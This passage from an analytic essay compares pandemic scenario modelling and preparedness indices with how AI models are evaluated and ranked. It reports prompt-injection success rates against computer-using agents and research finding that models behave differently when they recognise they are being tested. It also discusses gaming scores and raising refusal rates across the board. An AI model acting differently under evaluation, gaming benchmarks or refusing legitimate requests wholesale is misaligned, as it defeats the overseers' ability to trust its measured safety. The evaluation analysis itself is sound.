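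The government had a better argument for the lockdown that needed hardly any modelling. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the MPs that hospitals in England had 536 COVID-19 patients on 7 September, over 2,500 by the start of October and more than 10,000 on the day he spoke. The 4,000-a-day curve added little to these figures and gave critics a reason to distrust the rest of the government's case.

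### Who asks for the scenarios

In December 2021 the dispute shifted from how the government presented scenarios to which ones modellers ran. In SPI-M-O's scenarios for the new Omicron variant, deaths peaked at 600 to 6,000 a day unless the government tightened restrictions. On 18 December, Fraser Nelson, the editor of *The Spectator*, questioned the group's chair, Graham Medley, on Twitter. Nelson objected in *My Twitter conversation with the chairman of the Sage Covid modelling committee* that a study from Medley's university assumed Omicron was as deadly as the earlier Delta variant. Analysts at the bank JP Morgan had adjusted the study for milder illness and found that the number of beds filled by COVID-19 patients at the end of January would be only 33% of the previous winter's peak, which hospitals could manage without new restrictions.

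Nelson asked why the modellers had not presented such a scenario. Medley replied, "We generally model what we are asked to model", and added that decision-makers were generally interested only in situations that required a decision.

Modelling only dangerous scenarios makes sense for an official who already knows that Omicron may be mild and wants to find out how bad the alternative could be. It is much less helpful to a minister deciding whether to act or wait. To apply the error-cost rule, the minister needs the probability of a dangerous wave, and these scenarios don't provide it.

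Medley disputed part of the premise when MPs questioned him in March 2022 (Science and Technology Committee, *UK science, research and technology capability and influence in global disease outbreaks*, 2022). He said that the modelling of 13 December had included severity as low as 10%, and that even a much milder variant looked likely to cause a challenging wave. He also denied any bias towards bad news, but said the worst thing for him as chair would be the government asking why nobody had told it how bad things could be. This precautionary value judgment affected the scenarios before any minister saw them.

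Deaths peaked at about 285 a day, less than half the lowest figure in the range. Medley had hoped that the lower case would look better than reality, so this error is more serious than the overestimate of 6,000, which was a worst case and should be worse than reality. He gave several reasons for the error, including a shorter time between one infection and the next, unknown effects of the booster campaign, and changes in behaviour as large as those during a lockdown. Danish modellers had allowed for people becoming more careful as hospital admissions rose, and Medley conceded that leaving this out may have been a mistake.

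SPI-M-O deliberately gave no probabilities. The MP Aaron Bell objected that a government might take precautions against something with a 1 in 20 chance, but not a 1 in 10,000 chance. Medley answered that the modellers did not know how dangerous the variant was, what the government would do or how the public would react. He is surely right about policy, since epidemiologists should not be expected to estimate how likely Parliament is to vote a certain way. His case is weaker on severity, because he accepted that experts could have given rough probabilities if they had had time.

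A year later, Nelson's *How Britain (narrowly) avoided lockdown last Christmas* quoted Medley as saying that the modellers had made sure the people they spoke to understood. Unlike officials, people who saw only the published range could not ask what a scenario left out.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry later supported Medley's complaint that the government told modellers too little. Its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* praises SAGE's advice for its quality and speed, but finds that the lack of clearly stated government objectives made it less effective. According to the fuller summary reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), SAGE's participants did not model a lockdown until mid-March 2020 because they did not believe ministers would find one palatable. Leaving that scenario out was a political judgment that nobody had asked them to make. Medley had told the Inquiry, according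 to openDemocracy, that "we cannot make a policy-neutral model". The Inquiry also found little evidence that decision-makers in any of the UK's four nations received substantive economic modelling.

The Inquiry used its own scenario to reach its most quoted finding, that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England's first wave. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports an objection from the professors Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson that this treats speculative modelling as historical fact. They are right that nobody observed the epidemic with an earlier lockdown. However, the figure of 23,000 is much less certain than the claim that locking down earlier would have reduced deaths. Rhodes and Lancaster (2022), in *Making pandemics big*, report that modellers cut their estimate of the epidemic's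 doubling time in March 2020 from 5–7 days to 3. At that speed, infections grow about fivefold in a week, so an earlier lockdown would very probably have saved many lives.

### The US Scenario Modeling Hub

American modellers turned the choice of scenarios into a formal step. From December 2020, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked many teams to run the same scenarios, so that differences between their results came from the models rather than the scenarios. In *Scenario Design for Infectious Disease Projections*, Runge, Shea and colleagues compare the process to designing an experiment. The coordinators first settle what the exercise is for and who will use it, in discussion with the modellers and public health agencies. They then choose one or two factors to vary and fix some of the others. Most rounds had four scenarios, made by combining a high and a low value of each of two factors.

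A factor can be a decision, such as which age groups to vaccinate, or an uncertainty, such as how fast immunity fades. Runge and colleagues consider a grid that combines one decision with one uncertainty the most important for decision-makers. The four scenarios in Round 9, in September 2021, covered vaccinating and not vaccinating children aged 5 to 11, each with and without a new variant. If vaccination does better in both cases, officials can go ahead without knowing whether the variant will come. If the better option depends on the variant, it may be worth waiting to learn more.

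Round 11 used data up to 18 December 2021, the day of Medley's exchange with Nelson. It also concerned Omicron, and it varied two factors, the variant's severity and a combination of how easily it spread and how well it escaped immunity. So little was known about severity that the hub chose a wide range. Anyone who read the design could see that it included a milder Omicron, without having to ask as Nelson did. The hub did not usually give the probability of each scenario either, but its grids made it easier to see what the modellers had varied.

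Runge and colleagues sorted the first 17 rounds by purpose. Three compared decisions, six combined a decision with an uncertainty, and eight varied only uncertainties. In the six combined rounds, the uncertainty never changed which option came out best. That was reassuring for officials, but Runge and colleagues ask whether the hub had picked the uncertainties that mattered most.

Runge and colleagues also found it surprisingly hard to recover the purpose of each round two years later. The same factor could play different roles. Vaccination counted as a decision early in 2021, when agencies were working out how hard to promote it, but as an uncertainty by May, when they seemed resigned to people's choices. A hospital manager would have treated it as an uncertainty throughout. Runge and colleagues therefore want designers to write down the purpose and the audience at the start.

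Designing a round took between 3 and 86 days, with a median of 32.5, and the hub never publicly released two of the 17 rounds. The hub projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths, so an official could have learned no more about lost schooling from it than from Report 9.

### The scenario inside an AI test

AI evaluators also choose scenarios, although they seldom call them that. For example, they have to decide what kind of user to assume. Anthropic's lower threshold for biological weapons is based on users with a basic technical background, whereas the novices in Active Site's trial had very little laboratory experience. The two groups may overlap, but a graduate who already knows how to keep cells alive might get more help from the same AI model than a novice would, or might hardly need it, and the trial cannot show which.

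Evaluators then choose the software around the model, which determines what the model can see, remember and do. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test that uses unfamiliar interactive puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3% on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. Claude therefore ranks above GPT-6.2 Astra when both use the standard setup, but a reader who sees only the headline score of 100% would put GPT-6.2 Astra first.

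Both of Astra's scores are correct, but they have different uses. The standard setup is fairer for comparing models because every developer gets the same one, while the adapted setup better shows what the model can do for somebody willing to build software for it. For a dangerous ability, the higher score matters more, since a determined attacker will not stick to the standard setup.

The number of attempts can matter just as much. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports a test in which an attacker tries to take control of an AI agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. When the agent operated a computer through its screen and used extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. With 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to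 57.1%. The same kind of attack never succeeded in a coding environment.

The success rate over many attempts can't be reliably calculated from the single-attempt rate. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would get through 86% of the time within ten attempts (1 − 0.822^10 ≈ 0.86) and almost always within 200. The measured rate within 200 attempts is lower, at 78.6%, which suggests that some targets resist however often the attacker tries. Evaluators therefore have to test repeated attempts directly, and a system card that gave only the single-attempt rate would leave out the persistent attacker, the kind most people worry about.

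Evaluators also have to decide how much effort to put into elicitation. In August 2025, before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained a version of the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, on the assumption that an attacker might do the same. It concluded that even this version did not reach its "High" threshold. This test is close to a reasonable worst case, and as in a pandemic plan, "reasonable" depends on a judgment about what is plausible. OpenAI had to judge how much money and skill a plausible attacker would have.

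Whether to switch off the safeguards depends on the question being asked. Switching them off, as Active Site did, suits someone worried about stolen weights or an attacker who has bypassed the filters, but a company's customers will normally use the safeguarded version. The hub would run both versions, each with a casual and a persistent attacker. In the Opus 4.6 test, additional safeguards helped even against 200 attempts, so the case for using them does not depend on how patient attackers are. Attackers' patience might still matter when deciding whether to release the agent at all, because a success rate of 57.1% is still very high.

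Evaluators choose the tasks, as METR does for its time-horizon estimates. They also choose the assumed user, software, number of attempts, elicitation methods and safeguards. Any of these choices can change the score even when the model stays the same. If test reports listed these assumptions beside each result, readers could see what kind of attacker the score describes.

### Where the comparison with epidemics breaks down

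In October 2020, Cambridge lowered its projections twice within 16 days as new data arrived, and outsiders could check the earlier projections against a public count of deaths. No comparable count exists for catastrophic misuse of AI. A company can count attempts to get around its filters, and break-ins by hackers leave some trace, but neither shows how often a rare attack would kill thousands of people.

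Years without an attack would be only weak evidence about which risk estimate is right. Suppose one evaluator puts the chance of a catastrophic attack at 1% a year and another puts it at 10%. The probability of five years without an attack is 0.99^5, or about 95%, under the first estimate and 0.9^5, or about 59%, under the second. Five such years would therefore favour the first estimate by a factor of only 1.6, even though the estimates differ tenfold. It would also be hard to tell whether the safeguards had worked or nobody had seriously tried to attack. The choice of scenario has more influence in AI evaluations than it had in modelling the pandemic because there is so little evidence to correct a bad one.

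Unlike viruses, people behave differently because somebody is modelling them, which is one reason the Omicron scenarios were inaccurate. AI models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with recognising a test, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. The same year, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found that models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being evaluated. Both experiments changed the models' awareness of being tested, so they are better evidence that this awareness affects behaviour than a correlation would be.

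Recognition seems to be getting more common. Anthropic reported it in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a higher share than for three earlier models. That figure measures how often recognition occurs, and cheema argues that Anthropic should also measure how much it changes what the model does.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations it takes for tests and 5% of those it takes for real. If it recognises 43% of an audit's conversations as tests, the audit will find misbehaviour in 0.43 × 1% + 0.57 × 5%, or about 3.3% of them. If a later model with the same two rates recognises 90%, the audit will find 1.4%. The later model would look more than twice as safe, although both misbehave in 5% of real conversations. Evaluators could avoid this by reporting the two rates separately, but only if they can tell which conversations the model took for tests, which its output may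 not reveal.

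## How weights decide scores and rankings

Evaluators can agree on every test result and still rank companies differently if they give the results different weights. Health researchers met the same problem when they ranked countries. In October 2019, shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, the Global Health Security Index (*GHS Index*, 2019) scored 195 countries on how well prepared they were for epidemics. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, produced the index with Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100, and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. By June 2020, according to *Should policy makers trust composite indices?*, both were among the worst-hit countries.

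### What went into the preparedness score

Researchers answered 140 questions about each country, most of them yes or no, and grouped the answers into 34 indicators and six categories. An international panel of experts set the weights at a meeting in 2019. The category scores in the GHS Index's *United States* profile show how the American total came about:

| Category | Weight | US score | Points |
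|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 16.3% | 83.1 | 13.5 |
| Detection and reporting | 19.2% | 98.2 | 18.9 |
| Rapid response | 19.2% | 79.7 | 15.3 |
| Health system | 16.7% | 73.8 | 12.3 |
| International norms | 15.8% | 85.3 | 13.5 |
| Risk environment | 12.8% | 78.2 | 10.0 |
| Total | 100% | | 83.5 |

The panel's weights had little effect on the United States ranking first. The country would have scored about 83 with equal weights, and CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps* reports that it had the highest score in four of the six categories.

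Adding up weighted scores had a larger effect, because it lets strengths make up for any weakness. The United States scored zero for exercising its response plans. That indicator made up 13.7% of the rapid response score, which made up 19.2% of the total, so the zero took off only 2.6 points (0.137 × 19.2). Someone who thinks an untested plan is nearly worthless would want a much larger penalty.

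The researchers also counted only public information. A country that could run the required laboratory tests but had not said so publicly scored "No". NTI found that scores correlated at 0.78 with a United Nations measure of online government services, but only at 0.44 with income per person. It thinks the first figure probably reflects the reliance on published evidence, so scores depended to some extent on how well governments put information online.

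NTI offered three other sets of weights and let users enter their own. It describes equal weights as free of subjective judgment, though it concedes that they assume everything matters equally. Equal weights also depend on how the designers divided up the subject. Detection has four of the 34 indicators, so it makes up 16.7% of the overall score if categories are weighted equally but only 11.8% if indicators are.

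### Scores and deaths

Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, lists six comparisons of the scores with countries' pandemic results, made between March and October 2020. All six found that countries rated better prepared were doing worse. Four calculated a correlation, with values from 0.31 to 0.41.

Goldschmidt thinks these researchers judged too soon. In 20 European countries, he found a correlation between scores and COVID-19 death rates of +0.52 in mid-2020 and no correlation at the end of that year. The correlation was −0.55 in July 2021 and −0.71 at the end of 2021, meaning that higher scores now went with lower death rates. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia had some of the lowest death rates in July 2020 and some of the highest a year later.

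Poor records also made death rates look low in some badly prepared countries. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found no clear relationship between preparedness scores and reported death rates 300 days after a country's first case. After the researchers corrected for missing data and age, a 10% higher score was associated with about 10% fewer deaths, although the uncertainty ranged from no difference to nearly 20% fewer.

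The early finding that preparedness went with more deaths has therefore not held up. It is less clear whether the index measured anything beyond wealth. In Goldschmidt's 20 countries, income per person predicted excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) just as well as the index did. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used the 2021 edition and data from 59 countries. Higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the link weakened when advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately. Only two of the six categories, early detection and risk environment, had a significant association with deaths in 2021. In 2019 the expert panel had given early detection a joint-highest weight and risk environment the lowest.

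That doesn't prove the panel wrong, because its weights had to reflect both facts and values. How much good surveillance reduces deaths is a factual question that pandemic data can help to answer. How much a country should care about stopping laboratory accidents or engineered viruses, compared with coping with a natural outbreak, is a value judgment. In *Risky Business*, NTI counted only the indicators relevant to COVID-19, and the American score fell to 76.8. AI scorecards have no comparable record of outcomes to check their weights against, so the weights depend even more on what their makers care about.

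### When two companies change places

Suppose an evaluator scores two invented companies out of 100 on how well they limit present harms and how well they plan for extreme risks:

| | Present harms | Extreme-risk planning | Total with 70/30 weights | Total with 30/70 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 80 | 40 | 68 | 52 |
| Company B | 60 | 65 | 61.5 | 63.5 |

A wins if present harms have 70% of the weight, and B wins if they have 30%. To find where the order switches, let w be the weight on present harms. A's total is 80w + 40(1 − w), or 40 + 40w. B's is 60w + 65(1 − w), or 65 − 5w. The two are equal when

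40 + 40w = 65 − 5w

45w = 25

w ≈ 0.56

The lead passes from B to A when the weight rises above that value. The weights set an exchange rate between the two scores. At 70/30, one point on present harms counts as much as 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, points on planning, and no test of either company can show whether that rate is right.

Rescaling the scores can also change the winner. NTI's formula gives the lowest scorer 0 and the highest 100. Applied here, it would give A scores of 100 and 0 and B scores of 0 and 100, and the order would switch at a weight of 0.5. With a weight of 0.53, B leads on the original scores and A leads on the rescaled ones. Only a company that leads on every criterion is certain to stay first under changes like these.

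### The AI Safety Index

The best-known AI scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, lists creating "reputational pressure" as an aim in its two-page summary. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the domains they knew best. The institute converted the grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged them within each domain and then averaged the six domains. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the overall grades to a wider audience.

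The experts could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a low grade for current harms came from benchmark results, lawsuits or military contracts. The weights between domains are easier to examine. Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall grade, so the four indicators on existential safety together count for as much as the ten on information sharing.

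Anthropic's first place hardly depends on those weights, since it leads in five domains and trails only OpenAI in the sixth, risk assessment. OpenAI's grade is at least as high as Google DeepMind's in all six. Fourth place is much less secure. Meta has a D− for current harms, while Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, have a C−. The published letters allow a rough recalculation:

| Company | Current harms | Average of other five domains | Total, equal weights | Total, half the weight on current harms |
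|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 0.7 | 1.12 | 1.05 | 0.91 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 1.7 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 1.09 |
| Z.ai | 1.7 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 1.02 |

Meta drops from fourth to sixth. The published totals (1.32 for Meta, 0.87 for Alibaba Cloud and 0.88 for Z.ai) are somewhat higher than the letter grades imply, because the institute evidently rounds domain scores down to the nearest letter. But Meta still comes sixth under any domain scores consistent with both the published totals and the rounded-down letters. A parent worried about how chatbots affect children now could reasonably prefer the ranking that puts Meta sixth. Someone who cares most about existential safety would learn little about how these three compare, since all got an F in that domain.

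Another option is to grade each company by its weakest domain. Anthropic and OpenAI would then tie at D+, Google DeepMind would get a D, and the other six would fail.

Choosing the indicators also involves value judgments. The 2026 edition added one on military use of AI, and the reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements". A reader who wants democracies to have the best military AI might give credit for the same contracts. Another indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company that thinks a prohibition would be dangerous can't do well on that indicator.

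Missing information is another problem. Only Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the institute's survey, and answering it is one of the 37 indicators. The institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it can't verify companies' claims. Its reviewers disagreed about how to interpret missing information. Some found little to evaluate about whistleblowing at some of the lower-ranked companies, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation. Lowering scores for missing information, as NTI did with laboratories, encourages companies to publish more, but a careful, secretive company could then score below a careless one that publishes a lot.

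### Framework ratings and capability indices

SaferAI's rating of 12 developers' safety policies is easier to check, because it publishes a score, a quotation and its reasoning for every company on every criterion. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it applied 65 weighted criteria in four groups. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. SaferAI also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion:

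| Group | Best commitments combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

The overall figure for such a company is 54%, the same as equal weights on the four groups would give. Someone who thought governance mattered most, and gave it 55% of the weight with 15% on each of the others, would get about 62%. With 10% on governance and 30% on each of the others, the figure would be about 50%. SaferAI's conclusion that companies could improve greatly by copying one another holds under either weighting, since the gap is at least 22 percentage points in every group.

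The standard for full marks is more open to dispute. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own domain on safety frameworks but left the grading to its reviewers, who gave Anthropic a B−. SaferAI's score of 34% would be a clear fail at most schools. The two organisations assessed different versions of Anthropic's policy, but the gap is probably due more to SaferAI's standards, which are adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Both organisations give credit for written commitments, which a company may not keep.

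Capability indices average test results. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, publishes one called the Intelligence Index. Version 4, from January 2026, gave equal weight to four categories: agents, coding, general tasks and scientific reasoning. A software firm might want coding to count for more than a quarter of the score, while a publisher might not want it to count at all.

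A test's influence on a ranking can also differ from its weight in the formula. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes leading models as nearly indistinguishable and many benchmarks as saturating, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. Suppose an index gives two tests equal weight. Model C scores 97 on the first and 60 on the second, and model D scores 99 and 40. C wins by 78.5 to 69.5. The first test gives D a one-point advantage in the index and the second gives C a ten-point advantage, so the second test decides the order almost alone. As models improve and their scores on an old test bunch near the maximum, that test has less influence on the ranking, even if its weight stays the same.

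### A price instead of a weighted score

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ranks four models by a single measure, which avoids combining unlike things. The measure is how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable way past a model's safeguards against chemical, biological and cyber misuse. For two of the models, the cost was under $300. FAR.AI found no reliable way past the safeguards of the other two and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. Readers can understand a price without knowing any weights, and a gap this wide would remain under most changes to the method.

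FAR.AI still chose to count an attack only if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and to base its headline prices on an attacker who makes little effort. A skilled attacker could find many more ways into some of the models. The ranking also gives no weight to usefulness, so a model that refused every question about chemistry would do very well on the chemistry part of the test.

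FAR.AI argues that if one model refuses an attacker, the attacker will try another, so everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest model available. The lowest price in the table may therefore matter more to a regulator than the average. A company choosing a model for its own customers has more reason to look at the price for the model it is considering.

### Counting failures by how common and how serious they are

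Most safety benchmarks give every failure the same weight, so a rude joke and instructions for making a bomb can each count as one failure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on binary rates, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refused. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled justification for the levels.

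Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make that kind of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using refusal rates from a benchmark called AIR 2024 and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Two of their four printed results do not follow from the formula. They give about 0.0115 for violence and extremism and 0.0012 for sexual content, but the formula gives 0.194 × 0.0079 ≈ 0.0015 and 0.152 × 0.0593 ≈ 0.0090. The corrected figures are:

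| Category | Failure rate | Prevalence | Failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

The errors reverse the order of the two largest categories. In the printed figures, violence and extremism are by far the bigger problem, but in the corrected figures sexual content causes almost six times as many failures as they do. Yu and colleagues' general argument still holds, because failure rates differ by a factor of about nine between the categories, while estimated failures differ by a factor of about 800.

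Although prevalence is a fact, weighting by it is a value judgment. It treats one failure on self-harm as no worse than one on sexual content. Someone who thought the self-harm failure was 1,000 times worse would rank self-harm first, with 11 × 1,000 = 11,000 against 9,014 for sexual content. Requests for help with a biological weapon are presumably much rarer still, so they would barely affect a score weighted only by prevalence. Evaluators who worry about catastrophes need to include severity in the weights.

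Yu and colleagues weight failures by urgency in a trial benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. After consulting experts, they gave the four urgency levels, numbered 0 to 3, weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. One failure at level 3 therefore counts as much as ten at level 1. If they had used the level numbers as weights, it would have counted as much as three.

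Yu and colleagues also estimate how many conversations each chatbot has. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model because the estimate assumed a 59% share of use for ChatGPT and 3% for Claude. Per conversation, the figures imply less potential harm from the OpenAI model, at about 0.34 units against 0.52 for Claude. A parent choosing a chatbot needs the figure per conversation, while an official deciding which company to approach first needs the total. These numbers rest on rough assumptions about how often teenagers use chatbots, and they are presented as illustrations, not as counts of injured people.

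### Working towards the score

Publishing a score gives companies a reason to raise it, which is what the makers of safety scorecards want. The Future of Life Institute advises each company on how to improve its future scores "with relatively modest effort". SaferAI suggests improvements for every criterion. The scorecard has worked if a company responds by appointing an independent risk officer or opening its tests to outsiders.

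The easiest way to raise a score may do little for safety. In the AI Safety Index, moving up one grade in any domain adds a sixth of a point to the total. In information sharing, publishing more documents might be enough to do that, whereas in existential safety it could take years of research and might still fail. A company interested only in its grade would start with the documents. The reviewers saw some signs of a gap between written commitments and practice. Companies without a safety framework earned some credit for signing general commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as generic, and several companies' records on whistleblowing did not match their written policies.

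Similarly, a model's benchmark score can rise without the model becoming safer in other conversations. Yu and colleagues found that 89% of the benchmarks they reviewed use a fixed dataset, so developers can train a model on similar questions, or accidentally on the same ones if they are online. A developer can also raise a refusal rate by making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including a frightened teenager's request for help.

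Evaluators can make scores harder to game by keeping part of their method secret, but this makes the evaluation less transparent. Because the Future of Life Institute's reviewers choose their own weights, companies can't calculate exactly which indicator would raise their grade most, but outsiders can't reproduce the grades. FAR.AI deliberately left some attacks out of its published test. Developers can't train against attacks they haven't seen, but readers have to trust FAR.AI that the hidden attacks are a fair test.

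## How axes, colours and error bars change what readers conclude

Most people see an evaluation result as a bar, a line or a coloured cell in a table, and somebody has chosen its scale and colours. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several research teams tested how such choices affect readers by showing people the same data in different forms. The form had a large effect on what people could read from a chart, a smaller and less consistent effect on how worried they felt, and no clear effect on the policies they supported.

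### The same deaths on two scales

On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal differences, so 10,000 deaths is as far from 20,000 as 20,000 is from 30,000. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so 100 is as far from 1,000 as 1,000 is from 10,000. Epidemiologists like logarithmic axes because an epidemic growing at a constant rate appears as a straight line, which bends when growth slows.

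The bend in a line on a logarithmic axis is easy to misread. Suppose total deaths rise from 4,000 to 12,000 in one week and to 22,000 in the next. The second week is worse, with 10,000 deaths compared with 8,000 in the first. But the total tripled in the first week and grew by a factor of only 1.83 in the second, so the line rises only about 55% as far in the second week (log 1.83 ÷ log 3 ≈ 0.55).

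In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) randomly gave 2,074 US residents either a linear or a logarithmic graph of total US COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020. People first answered questions about their worries and the policies they favoured. They then said in which of two six-day periods deaths had increased more, answered a similar question about a made-up infection, and predicted the total number of US deaths a week later (the actual figure was 54,256). The first row below and the average predictions come from the team's blog post, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020). The other percentages follow from the regression coefficients in the paper.

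| | Linear graph | Logarithmic graph |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right period for US deaths | 84% | 41% |
| Chose the right period for the made-up infection | 92% | 10% |
| Average prediction of US deaths | 63,429 | 71,250 |
| Prediction inside the 95% range of a statistical forecast | 41% | 30% |
| Prediction outside the 99% range | 53% | 64% |

Someone guessing between the two periods would have been right about half the time. The logarithmic group did worse, so many of them probably took a flatter line to mean fewer deaths. They were also about as confident in their answers as the linear group.

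Both questions asked about amounts, which a linear axis shows directly. In replies to readers of the post, Romano and colleagues accept that people might do better with a logarithmic graph on other questions, such as whether the spread had slowed.

The results on policy are much weaker than the paper's title suggests. In simple comparisons, the two groups did not differ significantly on closing businesses, when to reopen them, wearing masks or paying a tax to provide masks. Differences appeared only after Romano and colleagues adjusted for other answers. After this adjustment, the linear group wanted businesses to reopen about 15 days later than the other group did, but was less supportive of closing them and less willing to wear masks.

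The analysis adjusted for some answers that people gave after seeing the graph, including their answers to the comprehension questions. Most people can read a linear graph, but someone who reads a logarithmic one correctly is probably unusually good with numbers. Among people who gave the same answers, those who saw the logarithmic graph are therefore probably better with numbers than those who saw the linear one, which can produce a difference between the groups that the graph did not cause.

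In *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, Ryan and Evers (2021) showed 891 people graphs of cases in four countries. Those who saw logarithmic axes rated the danger and the need for government action lower, by well under a point on seven-point scales. They also expected to wear masks less, the opposite of what Romano and colleagues found after their adjustments. In two other studies, Ryan and Evers found that logarithmic axes made predictions less accurate, but only after departing from their preregistered analysis.

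In a Canadian experiment in early April 2020, Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues gave 2,500 survey respondents a linear graph of COVID-19 cases, a logarithmic graph or no graph (*Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, 2020). The three groups were about equally supportive of staying at home and expected to return to work at about the same time. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* tested the two scales for showing a person's own risk, and found that people trusted the linear one slightly more but did not see the risk as higher or lower with either scale.

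Sevi and colleagues suggest that Canadians had already made up their minds or seen many graphs of both kinds. More than half gave the stay-at-home rules the maximum score of 10. If either explanation is right, an unfamiliar chart about AI might sway readers more than these graphs did, because fewer people have firm opinions about AI or practice reading such charts.

### Forecasts and perceived risk

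In *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions*, Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues (2022) asked 2,549 people in California and New York to rate several COVID-19 risks from 1 to 7, before and after studying one of 34 charts of deaths in their state. Some charts showed weekly deaths and others showed the running total.

In October 2020, weekly deaths in California were falling, but the running total was still rising, as it does whenever there are new deaths. Seeing a chart of the running total raised people's ratings of the risk, while seeing the weekly chart made little difference. By December, weekly deaths were rising too, and both kinds of chart raised the ratings. People seem to have responded mainly to the slope of the line.

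How a chart showed uncertainty also affected the ratings. In December, a chart with separate forecasts from six models raised the average rating by 0.41 points, compared with 0.19 to 0.26 for the other designs. In October, a shaded 50% interval barely changed the ratings, and it lowered them when the chart showed weekly deaths.

These are small shifts on a seven-point scale, and Padilla and colleagues did not measure whether people then behaved differently. The questions also had no correct answers, so we can't tell whether the six-model chart alarmed people too much or the others alarmed them too little. Padilla and colleagues still advise communicators to choose a forecast display suited to the public response they want. Someone who puts caution first could accept that advice, but a defender of value-free reporting could not, because it lets experts decide how worried people should be and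 then draw the chart to fit. Communicators who follow the advice should at least state the response they want beside the chart.

### What policymakers asked for

Officials see more charts than survey volunteers do and have to act on them. Hadley, Rich and colleagues (2025) used their interviews in 13 countries and jurisdictions to find out which charts had helped, and reported the results in *Visual preferences for communicating modelling*. Most interviewees wanted simple charts, such as a line with the past on the left and projections on the right. They liked several scenarios to share the same vertical axis, so that a mild scenario doesn't look as tall as a disastrous one. Some teams added a horizontal line to mark the number of intensive care beds. This helps officials see when to act, but it also draws attention to hospitals and away from harms such as lost schooling.

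The interviewees disagreed about how to show uncertainty. Many modelling groups stopped drawing a central line because officials focused on its exact values. New Zealand's modellers drew 10 to 15 individual runs of the model instead. But South Korea's government found multiple estimates confusing and wanted to know whether cases were going up or down, so its modellers switched to best estimates. Advisers in New Zealand called charts with very wide intervals "crayon diagrams", because someone could have drawn them with a crayon.

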